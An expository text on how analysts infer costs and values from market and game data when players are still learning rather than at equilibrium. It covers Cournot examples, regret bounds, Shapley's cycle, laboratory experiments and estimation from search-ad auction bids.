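Suppose the government plans a tax of 9 per unit. The true cost of supplying a unit rises to 19, and long-run output falls from 30 to 27 per firm. The analyst who saw only the first period adds 9 to the estimated cost of 55 and predicts an output of 12 per firm, a price of 76 instead of 46, and tax revenue of 216 per period instead of 486.

The analyst still predicts the *change* in output correctly. Output falls by 3 per firm in both calculations, because with straight-line demand the effect of a small tax doesn't depend on the cost. But the analyst can't rely on this for large taxes. At a tax of 45, the analyst would expect the market to close, but each firm would still produce 15, and no other tax would raise more revenue.

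An evaluation soon after the tax could mislead in the opposite direction. If the tax begins right after the first period, the firms' best response to 15 is 33, and they move halfway there, to 24. Output rises by 9, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the tax encouraged production, even though output would have risen by 11.25 without it.

### Slowness mistaken for collusion

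An analyst who already knows the cost can instead ask how hard the firms are competing. If the two firms acted as one, they would maximise their joint profit by producing 22.5 units each. The price would be 55, and each would earn 1,012.5 instead of 900.

Suppose they start there without any agreement and again move halfway to their best responses. Their outputs are 22.5, 28.13 and 29.53. Economists often measure competition with a *conjectural variation*. Each firm acts as if its rival would add this many units for every unit it adds itself. In this market it equals the profit per unit divided by the firm's output, minus 1, so it is 0 in equilibrium and 1 under perfect collusion. Here it falls from 1 to 0.2 to 0.05, as it would if a cartel had formed and then collapsed within two periods.

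What the firms do next can separate the two explanations. At 22.5, either firm could earn about 127 more by switching to its best response. Members of a cartel have to resist that temptation, perhaps because they fear retaliation, while learners gradually follow it. But if these firms moved only 2% of the way each period, they would still be making just 24.5 each after ten periods, and a short record would look much like collusion. (High prices set by pricing algorithms raise the same doubt.)

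Without cost data, the analyst can't even be sure that the price is too high. Firms in a cartel with a cost of 10 would each produce 22.5 units, and so would competing firms with a cost of 32.5. Aguirregabiria (2019), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, points out that almost any behaviour can pass as non-collusive if the analyst is free to choose the costs.

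### Telling the sources of error apart

Different mistakes can produce similar wrong answers but need different remedies. In each of these cases the true cost is 10:

| Source of error | Example | Inferred cost | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient data | Two firms in their first period, at 15 each | 55 | Yes, if it comes from later periods |
| Play that never settles | Four firms that always jump to their best responses, averaged over time | −12.5 | No |
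| Pooling different stages | Firms at 30 in half of all towns and at 15 in the other half | 32.5 | Not if it only adds more towns like these |
| Mistaken beliefs read as costs | Two firms that each expect the other to make 60 | 55 | Only if the firms correct their beliefs |

If play never settles, averaging output over time sometimes gives the correct cost. It does for three firms that each start at 15 and always jump to their best responses, so that they alternate between 15 and 30 forever. With four firms, the swings grow until each firm alternates between 0 and 45, and the average gives a negative cost.

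Pooling can also make firms appear to collude. In the example with towns at different stages, the average output is 22.5 per firm, which is what a cartel would choose, although no firm in any town produces that amount.

Players in the same market can also be at different stages of learning. Suppose a newcomer makes 15 units and an experienced rival correctly anticipates this and makes 37.5. If the analyst infers each firm's cost separately, the estimate for the experienced firm is correct, at 10, because that firm is best-responding. Only the newcomer's estimate is wrong, at 32.5. Even a single company can be at several stages. Nekipelov and colleagues found that part of each advertiser's account looked like best-responding, but errors in most of its listings suggested the advertiser was still learning how to bid on them.

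When players are still adapting, an analyst who assumes equilibrium can mistake inexperience for inefficiency. Aguirregabiria and Jeon (2018), in *Firms' Beliefs and Learning*, describe how Hortaçsu and Puller (2008) studied electricity generators in Texas using data on each firm's production costs. Large firms' offers were best responses to their rivals' offers, but small firms supplied little power even when supplying more would have been profitable. Without the cost data, an analyst who assumed equilibrium would have concluded that the small firms' power was expensive to produce.

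A firm can respond to its beliefs without delay and still be wrong about its rival. If it expects the rival to make 60, its best choice given that belief is to make 15. The inferred cost rises by one unit for each unit by which both firms overestimate their rival's output. Aguirregabiria shows that when the analyst knows demand but not costs, *any* belief is consistent with observed behaviour for some cost function. If the analyst also knows costs, they can infer the belief from the firm's output. An output of 15 and a cost of 10 imply that the firm expected 60, and the analyst can test the equilibrium assumption directly by comparing that with the rival's actual output.

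Steady play does not establish equilibrium. If both firms kept expecting 60 whatever happened, they would stay at 15, and the analyst would infer a cost of 55 every time.

Mistaken beliefs can also distort estimates of how much rivals hurt each other. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2017, reviewed by Aguirregabiria and Jeon) found that in the early 1990s Burger King underestimated how likely McDonald's was to open a second restaurant in a British district where it already had one. The number of McDonald's restaurants in a district had almost no effect on whether Burger King opened another of its own there. If we ignore Burger King's mistake, this suggests that it had little to fear from McDonald's. Allowing for the mistake gave more plausible estimates of the effect of competition. Aguirregabiria and Magesan estimate that correct beliefs would have raised Burger King's profits by almost 3% in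 1991 but by practically nothing in 1995.

### When the bias is negligible

In the two-firm market, the bias is small if the firms start near equilibrium or have had time to reach it since conditions last changed. A new tax, a new competitor or a jump in costs restarts the adjustment, so the bias depends more on the time since the last such change than on the age of the market.

An analyst with a long record can assume equilibrium only for the part of it where play seems to have settled, then use the payoffs estimated from that part to study the rest. Aguirregabiria and Jeon describe this approach, which researchers have used for newly opened markets in liquor and electricity. In the two-firm example, the last row of the table gives a cost of 10.7. If the cost was the same in the first period, each firm must have expected its rival to make about 59, close to the true 60. The method fails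 if payoffs changed between the two parts.

Whether an error is small enough depends on how the estimate will be used. In Huck and colleagues' experiment, total output averaged about 83 in one version and 84 in the other, close to the equilibrium of 79.2. The equilibrium formula turns these averages into unit costs of −3.5 and −5.4, when the true cost was 1. Those errors are modest in a market where the price can go up to 100, but the estimates would be useless to anyone who needed to know whether the firms' costs had doubled.

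Play can also look settled long before it is. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) reports on experimental markets that ran for 1,200 periods, when earlier experiments had typically stopped after about 50. Participants didn't know how their profits depended on output, but saw what everyone produced and earned. Each unit cost 10, and with two firms the equilibrium price was twice the cost, so an analyst who assumed equilibrium would estimate the cost by halving the price. Using the median price, that estimate is 7 for the first 50 periods. Output then fell past the equilibrium level without settling there, and participants came close to full collusion, which raises the estimate to 45 for the middle 400 periods and 54 for the last 400. The estimate for the first 400 periods as a whole is 9.2, which is nearly right, but only because very competitive play and collusive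 play offset each other. Discarding those periods as a transient would therefore make the estimate worse.

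## Do players who learn end up at an equilibrium?

The two Cournot firms that moved halfway to their best responses reached equilibrium within a few periods, so an analyst who waited could safely use the equilibrium formula. In other games, learners never reach equilibrium. How much this matters depends on what fails to settle. *Play* settles if the probabilities with which players choose their next actions stop changing. The *time average* settles if the share of all past rounds in which players took each action stops changing. If a player strictly alternates between two actions, each action's share settles at one half, but play does not settle, because the next move is always predictably the other action. Equilibrium-based inference usually starts from these shares, so it can still work when play does not settle, if the shares settle at their equilibrium values.

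### What low regret guarantees

Some simple learning rules guarantee low regret whatever the other players do. One is *exponential weights*, under which a player raises the odds of an action in proportion to what it would have earned, whether or not they played it. For a player with *k* actions, payoffs within a range of width *h* and a well-chosen learning speed, Hartline shows that expected regret after *T* rounds is at most

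$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}$$

In the coffee game with a cost of 6, payoffs run from −2 to 4, so the worst-case guarantee on regret falls below 0.1 a day after about 10,000 mornings, or 27 years. Regret often falls much faster than this.

If every player's regret shrinks to zero, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues describe as a folk result. This follows because the frequencies form a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has regret. But they can keep drifting inside the set, which can be large. In the coffee game's three Nash equilibria, the share of days on which both sellers open is either zero or four-ninths, whereas in its coarse correlated equilibria that share can be anything from zero to a half, and Alice's own opening rate can be anything from 0 to 1. Low regret alone therefore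 doesn't justify assuming Nash equilibrium.

### Loops that average out

In this version of *matching pennies*, Alice and Bob each show a coin as heads or tails. Alice wins 3 if both coins show heads and 1 if both show tails, and Bob wins 1 if they differ. The analyst knows everything except Alice's prize for matching on heads. In the only Nash equilibrium, Alice shows heads half the time and Bob a quarter of the time.

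Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that Alice and Bob show heads. If both use exponential weights and learn in very small steps, their log-odds change at the rates

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=4y-1,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=1-2x$$

When Bob shows heads more than a quarter of the time, Alice moves towards heads. Once she shows heads more than half the time, Bob moves towards tails. When his share of heads falls below a quarter, Alice moves back towards tails, and so on. The quantity $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)^3$ never changes, so the players circle the equilibrium forever without getting closer to it.

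Their average play over a full loop still matches the equilibrium exactly. Alice's log-odds end the loop where they started, so 4*y* − 1 averaged zero, and Bob's average probability of heads is 1/4. By the same reasoning, Alice's is 1/2. An analyst who uses Bob's average over the full loop correctly infers a prize of (1 − 1/4)/(1/4) = 3, but one who samples only a stretch in which Bob shows heads half the time infers a prize of 1.

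Larger steps can change the path a great deal. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three step-by-step models, including exponential weights, that become identical as the steps shrink. At ordinary step sizes the models can behave very differently, even in symmetric games with two actions. Learning can also be *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different paths. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reviews results showing that time averages can converge even when play is chaotic or moves ever further from equilibrium. An analyst may therefore be able to infer payoffs from a path that is unpredictable.

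### Shapley's cycle

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that average play can also fail to converge to an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example when a loss is larger than a win. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A large population plays in random pairs, and everyone uses fictitious play, which means best-responding to the shares of rock, paper and scissors in all past play. In the only equilibrium, each action has a share of one third.

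The population plays rock for a long run, then paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each run lasts about twice as long as the one before, because players need more new evidence to outweigh a longer history. If one run of rock lasts 100 rounds, paper follows for 200, scissors for 400 and rock for 800. At the end of every rock run, the shares of all past play are close to 4/7 rock, 2/7 scissors and 1/7 paper. At the end of every paper run, paper has the 4/7 share, so the shares never settle.

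Suppose the analyst knows every payoff except the prize for winning with scissors, and the record stops at the end of a run of rock, when the shares of play are 4/7 rock, 1/7 paper and 2/7 scissors. Against those shares, rock and paper both earn 0 on average, so in equilibrium scissors would have to earn 0 too. Scissors loses 2 against rock and wins only against paper, so an analyst who assumes equilibrium would infer a prize of 8, when the true prize is 1. A record eight times as long would end at the same point in the cycle and give the same answer. At most other stopping points no prize would fit, so the analyst would at least have a sign that something was wrong.

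People in experiments tend to give more weight to recent rounds. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) shows that if players gradually forget old rounds, the runs stop getting longer, the population goes round the cycle at a steady pace, and the time average converges. As forgetting and noise become small, this average approaches a point called the *TASP*, for "time average of the Shapley polygon" (the polygon is the path that beliefs follow).

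In the symmetric game above, the TASP and the Nash equilibrium both give each action a share of one third, so the analyst would infer the right prize. In a less symmetric version that Benaïm and colleagues analyse, the equilibrium shares are 28%, 31% and 41%, and the TASP shares are about 29%, 34% and 37%. Someone who looked only at averages could easily mistake this for slightly noisy equilibrium play. But when Benaïm and colleagues add a fourth action to another version, that action's share is 85% in the equilibrium and zero in the TASP.

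### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no learning rule in a very broad class always reaches equilibrium. The rules in this class are *uncoupled*, meaning that the way a player adjusts depends on their own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Nearly every learning rule that economists fit to data is uncoupled, since people rarely know their rivals' payoffs.

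One of their examples has three players in a circle, each with two actions and each wanting to choose differently from the next player. In equilibrium, everyone plays each action with 50% probability. Suppose player 1 instead plays one action with 52% probability while the others stay at 50%. A slight change in player 3's payoffs would make this point the equilibrium, so a rule that always converges would have to keep player 1 at 52% in the changed game. But player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at 52% in the original game. The same holds for the other players, so nobody corrects their own small deviation while the others are at 50%. For play to converge, the rates at which small disturbances grow would have to add up to a negative number. Without self-correction they add up to zero, so some disturbances grow.

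The theorem covers uncoupled rules that are smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time, and respond only to the current state. No such rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium throughout a family of games that includes this one and games with similar payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell don't assume that players try to do well, so the result also holds for cleverer players unless they learn about each other's payoffs. However, uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate through their shared history.

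Randomness and memory provide a way out. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, give a rule that eventually reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one:

1. If everyone did the same thing in the last two rounds and your action was a best response, repeat it.
2. Otherwise, choose at random.

This is a random search with a test for when to stop. With ten players, ten actions each and one pure equilibrium, random draws hit the equilibrium once every ten billion rounds on average. If players have longer memories, similar rules can bring the frequencies of play close to mixed equilibria. An analyst can't assume that firms in a real market have had time for such a search.

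Milionis and colleagues drop the requirement that rules be uncoupled, so players may know everything about each other's payoffs. They study a two-player game with three actions each, in which the Nash equilibria form a closed loop. If play flowed smoothly onto the loop from every starting point, it would continuously deform the space of strategies, which has no hole, into a loop, which has one. That is impossible, just as you can't slide every point of a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it. So either some starting points lead elsewhere, or play moves away from some equilibria.

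Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out two limits of this theorem. The game it uses is *degenerate*, meaning that it depends on numerical coincidences that almost no game has, and the proof uses a demanding definition of convergence. In non-degenerate games, one can always choose an equilibrium and have the players move straight towards it. Milionis and colleagues also extend the theorem to approximate equilibria, where the exceptions don't depend on coincidences. For a whole region of games, no deterministic, memoryless dynamic has the approximate equilibria as exactly the points where play can end up or recur. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, their method works for approximations of up to about 0.09.

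Players can go straight to an equilibrium only if they already know where it is. Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can quickly find a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, unless a large class of apparently hard problems is easy. Hartline concludes that if algorithms can't generally find equilibria, people can't either. But the proof concerns the worst cases as games grow, and anyone can solve the coffee game by hand. It also leaves open whether players could reach equilibrium by following easily computed steps for an extremely long time. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no dynamic with such steps converges in all games, unless those same hard problems are easy. They prove versions of this for particular families of dynamics, but the general conjecture is unproven.

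### Where learning does settle, and at which equilibrium

Despite these theorems, players can still learn to reach equilibrium in games with helpful structure. A game is *dominance-solvable* if each player has only one action left after repeatedly removing actions that are worse than some alternative, whatever the others do. The two-firm Cournot market is an example. No firm should ever make more than 45 units. If its rival makes at most 45, it should make at least 22.5. If its rival makes at least 22.5, it should make at most 33.75, and the range keeps narrowing towards 30. Players who learn to abandon dominated actions will therefore end up at the equilibrium. With four firms, the elimination stops after the first step, because three rivals making 45 each could leave no room in the market for the fourth. Low swap regret is enough to lead players to the equilibrium of a dominance-solvable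 game, but low regret isn't, because some coarse correlated equilibria include dominated actions.

In a *potential game*, a single number, called the potential, changes by exactly a player's gain or loss whenever that player alone switches. The coffee game is a potential game. With a cost of 6, its potential is 0 if both sellers stay home, 4 if one opens and 2 if both do. If the sellers take turns revising their choices, each profitable switch raises the potential, so they must stop with one stall open. If they both respond simultaneously to what happened the day before, they can alternate forever between both opening and both staying home. Whether they reach an equilibrium therefore depends on the timing of moves as well as on payoffs.

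In two-player zero-sum games, the share of rounds in which each player chooses each action converges to equilibrium under fictitious play, even if play keeps cycling. Convergence is also easier if players barely affect one another, because each then faces an almost fixed problem. Hamed, Marden and Shamma prove a result of this kind for players with simplified models of a shared environment in *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling* (2026).

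Where a game has several equilibria, learning can also determine which one players reach. Players are unlikely to settle at the coffee game's mixed equilibrium. If Bob opens slightly less often than two days in three, Alice gains by opening more, which gives Bob a reason to open even less. Suppose each seller repeats yesterday's choice if it was a best response and otherwise tosses a coin. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that players who follow this rule reach a pure equilibrium in almost any two-player game that has one. If both sellers start on the square, they reach one after two days on average, and the coin tosses determine who keeps the square.

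This affects counterfactual predictions. If Alice already has the square to herself, the city's proposed fee of 2 would not change what either player does, because she would still earn 2 a day and Bob would still lose by joining her.

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, analyse a learning rule that favours certain equilibria. Players hold beliefs about their rivals, test them against what they see and replace those that fail. They also occasionally try new beliefs, more often when their payoffs are low. In the long run they spend almost all their time near equilibria in which the least satisfied player does as well as possible. If one equilibrium gives each player 5 and another gives them 9 and 3, the first prevails, because the player getting 3 experiments more often and keeps disrupting the second equilibrium. If players differ in how readily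 dissatisfaction makes them experiment, the outcome can instead favour the player who experiments most readily. An analyst who sees the equilibrium with payoffs of 5 can't conclude that the players care about fairness.

### How common is failure?

Drawing payoffs at random gives one measure of how common non-convergence is. In a two-player game with two actions each and independently drawn payoffs, there is a 3/4 chance that at least one player has a dominant action, which makes the game dominance-solvable. There is a 1/8 chance of two pure equilibria, as in the coffee game, and a 1/8 chance of none, as in matching pennies. If the players take turns best-responding, they cycle only when there is no pure equilibrium.

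Cycling becomes much more common as the number of actions grows. Players who start at random and take turns to best-respond have a 48% chance of ending at a pure equilibrium when each has ten actions, and about a 17% chance when each has a hundred. If they don't reach one, they cycle forever. More realistic learners may not follow such a cycle exactly, or may settle at a mixed equilibrium, so these figures don't apply directly to other learning rules. But Milionis and colleagues cite numerical studies suggesting that chaos is typical and can appear even in small games.

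These counts depend heavily on how the payoffs are drawn. If the players receive identical payoffs, best responses made in turn never cycle. Among zero-sum games, a third of those with two actions per player have no pure equilibrium, and only about one in 9,000 of those with ten actions per player has one. But players' average behavior under fictitious play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games, so frequent cycling doesn't always mean frequent errors in inference.

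Whether players reach an equilibrium also depends on how many there are. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that if there are enough players relative to the number of actions, a simple dynamic reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. But in real markets, firms' payoffs usually respond to prices and quantities in regular ways, which can make convergence more or less likely than in a randomly drawn game of the same size.

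### A laboratory test

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010), in *Testing the TASP*, designed an experiment in which equilibrium and the learning cycle lead to very different averages. Participants played rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, called Dumb in the paper but given a neutral label in the experiment, as were the other actions. In the unstable version, a win paid 120, a tie 90 and a loss 0. In the stable version, a win paid 150, a tie 60 and a loss 0. In both, Dumb paid 90 against each of the other three actions and 0 against itself, and those three each paid 20 against Dumb.

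Both games have the same single Nash equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time. Fictitious play converges to this equilibrium in the stable game, but in the unstable game it leads to a cycle of rock, paper and scissors in which players never choose Dumb. Quantal response equilibrium, which allows for noisy choices, predicts that players choose Dumb between 25% and 50% of the time, and equally often in both games if they are equally noisy.

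In the main experiment, 144 people played in groups of 12 for 80 rounds, with a new random partner each time. Half of the sessions had stakes two and a half times as high as the others. The last column below shows what an analyst would infer if they knew every payoff except the 90 that Dumb earns against the other actions, and took the overall shares for a Nash equilibrium:

| Game and stakes | Dumb, all rounds | Dumb, last five rounds | Inferred payoff (true value 90) |
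|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, high | 26% | 36% | 77 |
| Unstable, low | 37% | 44% | 82 |
| Stable, high | 38% | 43% | 82 |
| Stable, low | 42% | 43% | 84 |

Participants chose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high stakes, where the theory of learning predicts the largest departure from equilibrium. But they never came close to abandoning it, and they tended to choose it more often over time. In longer sessions of 160 rounds with high stakes, Dumb's share of choices in the second half was between 33% and 40% in the unstable game and higher in the stable one.

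Cason and colleagues suggest that participants responded too weakly to payoffs for the full cycle to develop. Their estimates of payoff sensitivity are far below the level at which the equilibrium should become unstable. They could not reject the hypothesis that 20 of the 144 participants were choosing completely at random. The experiment is therefore better evidence that stability affects behaviour than that people follow Shapley's cycle.

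Allowing for noise would not fix an equilibrium analysis. An analyst who knew all the payoffs and fitted a quantal response equilibrium to the overall choice shares under high stakes would conclude that people in the unstable game were about 17 times as noisy as people in the stable game, even though the participants came from the same pool and faced the same stakes.

Other experiments found averages much closer to equilibrium. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006), in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, had fixed pairs play one of two three-action games. Average play was close to equilibrium in every treatment, though play cycled strongly. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, let groups of eight adjust their choices almost continuously, with a colour map showing which choices were currently profitable. Cycles persisted even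 in the stable game, but were larger in the unstable ones. In one unstable game the equilibrium shares were 25%, 25% and 50%, and the TASP was about 24%, 31% and 45%. Average play was fairly close to Nash equilibrium, and closer to the TASP where the two differed.

### When averaging rescues the estimate

In matching pennies under exponential weights, a player's log-odds change each round by the learning speed times the difference in payoff between the two actions. Over *T* rounds, the average payoff difference is therefore the total change in log-odds divided by *T* times the learning speed. This average shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, provided the player never becomes nearly certain to choose either action. The player is then almost indifferent on average, as in a mixed equilibrium.

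Suppose Alice's learning speed is 0.1 and her probability of heads stays between 0.7% and 99.3%, so her log-odds change by at most 10. After 1,000 rounds, Bob's observed share of heads must be within 2.5 percentage points of 25%, and the analyst will infer a prize between about 2.6 and 3.4. After 100 rounds, his share could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

With three or more players, the analyst has to average the rivals' *joint* actions. If two rivals each open half the time but always on the same days, a third seller never faces exactly one of them, but multiplying their separate shares would suggest that this happens half the time.

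Averaging play over time doesn't recover an equilibrium if players become nearly certain of each action in turn, as in Shapley's cycle, or if forgetting makes the average settle away from equilibrium. The first problem is visible in a long record, because the share of each action in the first half differs from its share in the whole. The second is harder to detect, since the shares can be steady. The analyst can test for cycles by checking whether today's choices depend on yesterday's, but finding cycles doesn't show whether the average is wrong. The analyst can also simulate several plausible learning rules in the estimated game. If the simulated players' average differs from the equilibrium that the analyst assumed, the assumption behind the estimate fails under those rules.

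The direction of the error can matter in markets. *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2020) studied sellers in a market whose only equilibrium has a spread of prices. When the equilibrium was stable under learning, participants' prices were close to the equilibrium distribution overall. When it was unstable, they were skewed towards the higher prices. An analyst who averaged the skewed prices and assumed equilibrium would have to attribute the difference to something else, such as higher costs or customers who compared fewer sellers.

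## What can be inferred from low regret alone?

An analyst who assumes equilibrium needs average play to converge to one, but low regret is a weaker assumption that doesn't require average play to converge at all. Nekipelov and colleagues used this assumption to estimate how much advertisers on a search engine value a click.

The advertisers compete in a *generalised second-price auction*. Each bids an amount per click, and higher bids win more prominent positions, which attract more clicks. For each click, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept the same position. The analyst can use the search engine's records to work out how many clicks any other bid would have brought and at what cost, so the only unknown is the value of a click to the advertiser.

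### The rationalizable set

Suppose Carol sells shoes online and competes with two rivals for two positions. The top position brings 100 clicks a day and the lower one 60. One rival always bids $1. The other bids $2 on quiet days and $4 on busy days, and half of all days are busy. If Carol never changed her bid, her average day would look like this:

| Carol's fixed bid | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
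|---|---|---|
| Below $1 | 0 | $0 |
| Between $1 and $2 | 60 | $60 |
| Between $2 and $4 | 80 | $130 |
| Above $4 | 100 | $300 |

In fact she bids $1.50 for the first half of the record and $3 for the second half, so she averages 70 clicks a day for $95. Had she always bid $3, she would have had 10 more clicks a day for $35 more. If a click is worth *v*, this would have earned her 10*v* − 35 more per day, so her regret can be no more than *ε* only if 10*v* − 35 ≤ *ε*. Every alternative bid *b* gives an inequality of this kind:

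$$v\,\Delta P(b) \le \Delta C(b) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta P(b)$ is the change in average clicks from always bidding *b*, and $\Delta C(b)$ is the change in average cost.

On a graph with *v* on one axis and *ε* on the other, each inequality permits the pairs on one side of a straight line, a region called a half-plane. The pairs that satisfy every inequality make up the *rationalizable set*. This set is convex because it is an overlap of half-planes, so if two pairs fit the record, every pair on the line between them does too. The convexity depends on profit being a straight-line function of the value of a click. Nekipelov and colleagues note that in other games the set can have any shape.

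For Carol, the inequalities that matter at low levels of regret come from always bidding $1.50 and always bidding $3. Together they give

$$3.5-\frac{\varepsilon}{10}\ \le\ v\ \le\ 3.5+\frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

A click must be worth exactly $3.50 if the analyst allows no regret, between $3 and $4 if the analyst allows regret of $5 a day, and between $2 and $5 if the analyst allows $15 a day.

Suppose a click is really worth $5. Carol's best fixed bid is then $3, and her early low bids cost her $30 a day, or $15 a day averaged over the whole record. The analyst's range includes $5 only if it allows for average regret of at least $15 a day. Assuming no regret gives a single value, $3.50, which is wrong. It would still give $3.50 if Carol had bid low for only the first 1% of the record, although allowing regret of 30 cents a day would then be enough to include $5. If she had bid $3 from the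 start, every value from $3.50 to $8.50 would be consistent with no regret.

### Choosing a single value

Nekipelov and colleagues summarise each set by the value with the smallest *relative* regret, which is the loss as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. For Carol's record, that value is $3.50, with a regret of zero. Because this method selects the value that makes her look most competent, it doesn't show that she was learning.

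Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017) point out in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* that the rule also favours high values, because a given loss is a smaller share of a larger profit. Suppose Carol had instead bid $1.50 on quiet days and $5 on busy days. She would have averaged 80 clicks for $230 a day, when always bidding $3 would have brought the same 80 clicks for $130. Her regret is at least $100 a day whatever a click is worth, and exactly $100 for every value from $3.50 to $8.50. But her relative regret is 67% at $3.50 and 18% at $8.50, so the rule picks $8.50.

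Jalaly and colleagues minimise regret in dollars instead, which in this case would not narrow the range of possible values. The choice affects estimates of how far advertisers *shade* their bids, or bid below their value. Carol's average bid of $3.25 is 93% of the lowest value in the range and 38% of the highest.

### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose the accounts of nine advertisers in one industry who changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, and so probably used software to bid. Each account contained many listings, which are separate ads with their own bids.

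Advertisers typically shaded their bids, with average bids at about 60% of the estimated value. In each account, the bids on nearly 30% of listings were consistent with some value at almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible relative regret was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret these as listings on which the advertiser was still learning. On one listing with high regret, for example, the advertiser was steadily raising the bid.

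The finding about regret is stronger than the one about shading. The method reports the smallest relative regret that any constant value could produce, so the advertisers' true regret was at least that high. The shading estimate relies on the rule that favours high values, and would be smaller if the analyst minimised regret in dollars. That rule could also partly explain why listings with more regret tended to show slightly more shading. Both findings assume that a click was worth the same all week. Bids for a few listings seemed to exceed the value of a click, and Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that those values may have changed during the week.

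Dropping the equilibrium assumption costs little in statistical precision. With *N* sampled auctions and fairly weak conditions on how clicks and costs vary with bids, the error in the estimated set shrinks at the rate

$$\left(\frac{\ln N}{N}\right)^{1/3}$$

The corresponding rate for estimating values under equilibrium is $N^{-1/3}$. For a million auctions, the extra factor is about 2.4. But these rates describe how accurately the analyst can locate the edges of the set, not how wide it is. If Carol always bids $3, the analyst can use more auctions to confirm that a click is worth between $3.50 and $8.50 to her, but not to narrow that range.

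### Bidders with small budgets

For some bidders, the range of values consistent with low regret has no upper limit. Jalaly and colleagues studied estate agents who bid for advertising space on Zillow, a US property website, while it was trying out auctions. Most had small budgets and spent them in full. If an agent spends $300 a month whatever he bids, his bid affects only how many views he gets for that money. If it already gets him as many as possible, he has no regret, whether a view is worth slightly more to him than its price or a hundred times more.

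Regret was also high for many of these agents relative to their estimated values. Most bid for themselves, without specialised software. Low regret is a reasonable assumption for algorithms designed to achieve it, but people's habits may not produce it. Hartline proves that no deterministic rule can guarantee low regret, because the environment could always make the predicted choice the wrong one. An analyst can at least detect high regret in the record, such as the regret from the mistimed bids that cost Carol $100 a day.

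Even without an upper limit on value, the analyst can sometimes tell whether one way of bidding was better than another. Zillow recommended a bid to each agent, and Jalaly and colleagues examined whether agents who ignored it did better. In the six markets they analysed most closely, about 29% of agents had less regret with their own bids than they would have had with the recommended ones, 21% had more, and half had the same. For an agent who always spends the whole budget, this comparison doesn't depend on what a view is worth, because more views for the same money are better at any value.

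### When players have private information

Carol's clicks were worth the same every day, but in many markets a player's costs change from one decision to the next and nobody else sees them. *Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) extends the approach to such cases, and to any game with a finite number of players and actions.

They use a version of coarse correlated equilibrium that includes private information. A *Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium* is a joint distribution of actions, private information and outside conditions that meets two requirements:

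1. Each piece of private information and each outside condition occurs as often as it really does in the game.
2. No player, whatever their private information, could gain by committing to one fixed action whenever they have that information.

Lomys and Magnolfi prove that players' regret vanishes for every piece of private information if and only if the frequencies in the record approach the set of these equilibria. The analyst can therefore use a list of inequalities instead of modeling a long history of learning, without knowing which algorithms the players used.

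For example, suppose that in the coffee game Bob opens on half of all days, at random, so Alice takes in 7 on average when she opens. Her cost is 3 on cheap days and 8 on expensive days. The analyst knows all this and sees that Alice opens on 60% of days, but doesn't know how many days are cheap. If Alice has no regret, she opens on every cheap day and never on an expensive one, so 60% of days are cheap.

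Suppose the analyst allows regret of up to 0.1 per day of the record for each cost. Staying home on a cheap day loses her 4, so she could have done that on at most 2.5% of all days. Opening on an expensive day loses her only 1, so she could have done that on up to 10% of all days. The share of cheap days is therefore between 50% and 62.5%. The lower bound is further from the share of days she opened because opening on an expensive day is the smaller loss.

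Lomys and Magnolfi do this by computer for larger games. They test each possible distribution of costs and keep it if some way of matching hidden costs to the observed actions satisfies both requirements, with some regret allowed.

### How much regret to allow

The analyst can't measure regret directly, because it depends on the unknown payoffs. Nekipelov and colleagues estimate regret and values together. Lomys and Magnolfi instead take the allowance from theorems about how quickly learning algorithms reduce their regret. For one player with one particular cost, they allow

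$$\varepsilon = \frac{n\,K\sqrt{\phi\,\ln k}}{\alpha\sqrt{N}}$$

Here *K* is the largest possible difference between that player's payoffs, *φ* is how often the cost occurs, *k* is the number of actions, *n* is the number of combinations of player and cost, and *N* is the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the allowance. The resulting *confidence region* contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − *α*.

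Lomys and Magnolfi intend the formula to cover sellers who see only the profit from the price they set. But $\sqrt{\ln k}$ is the rate for algorithms that also learn what every other price would have earned. Algorithms with less feedback can't generally match it, so the allowance for them should be larger when there are many prices.

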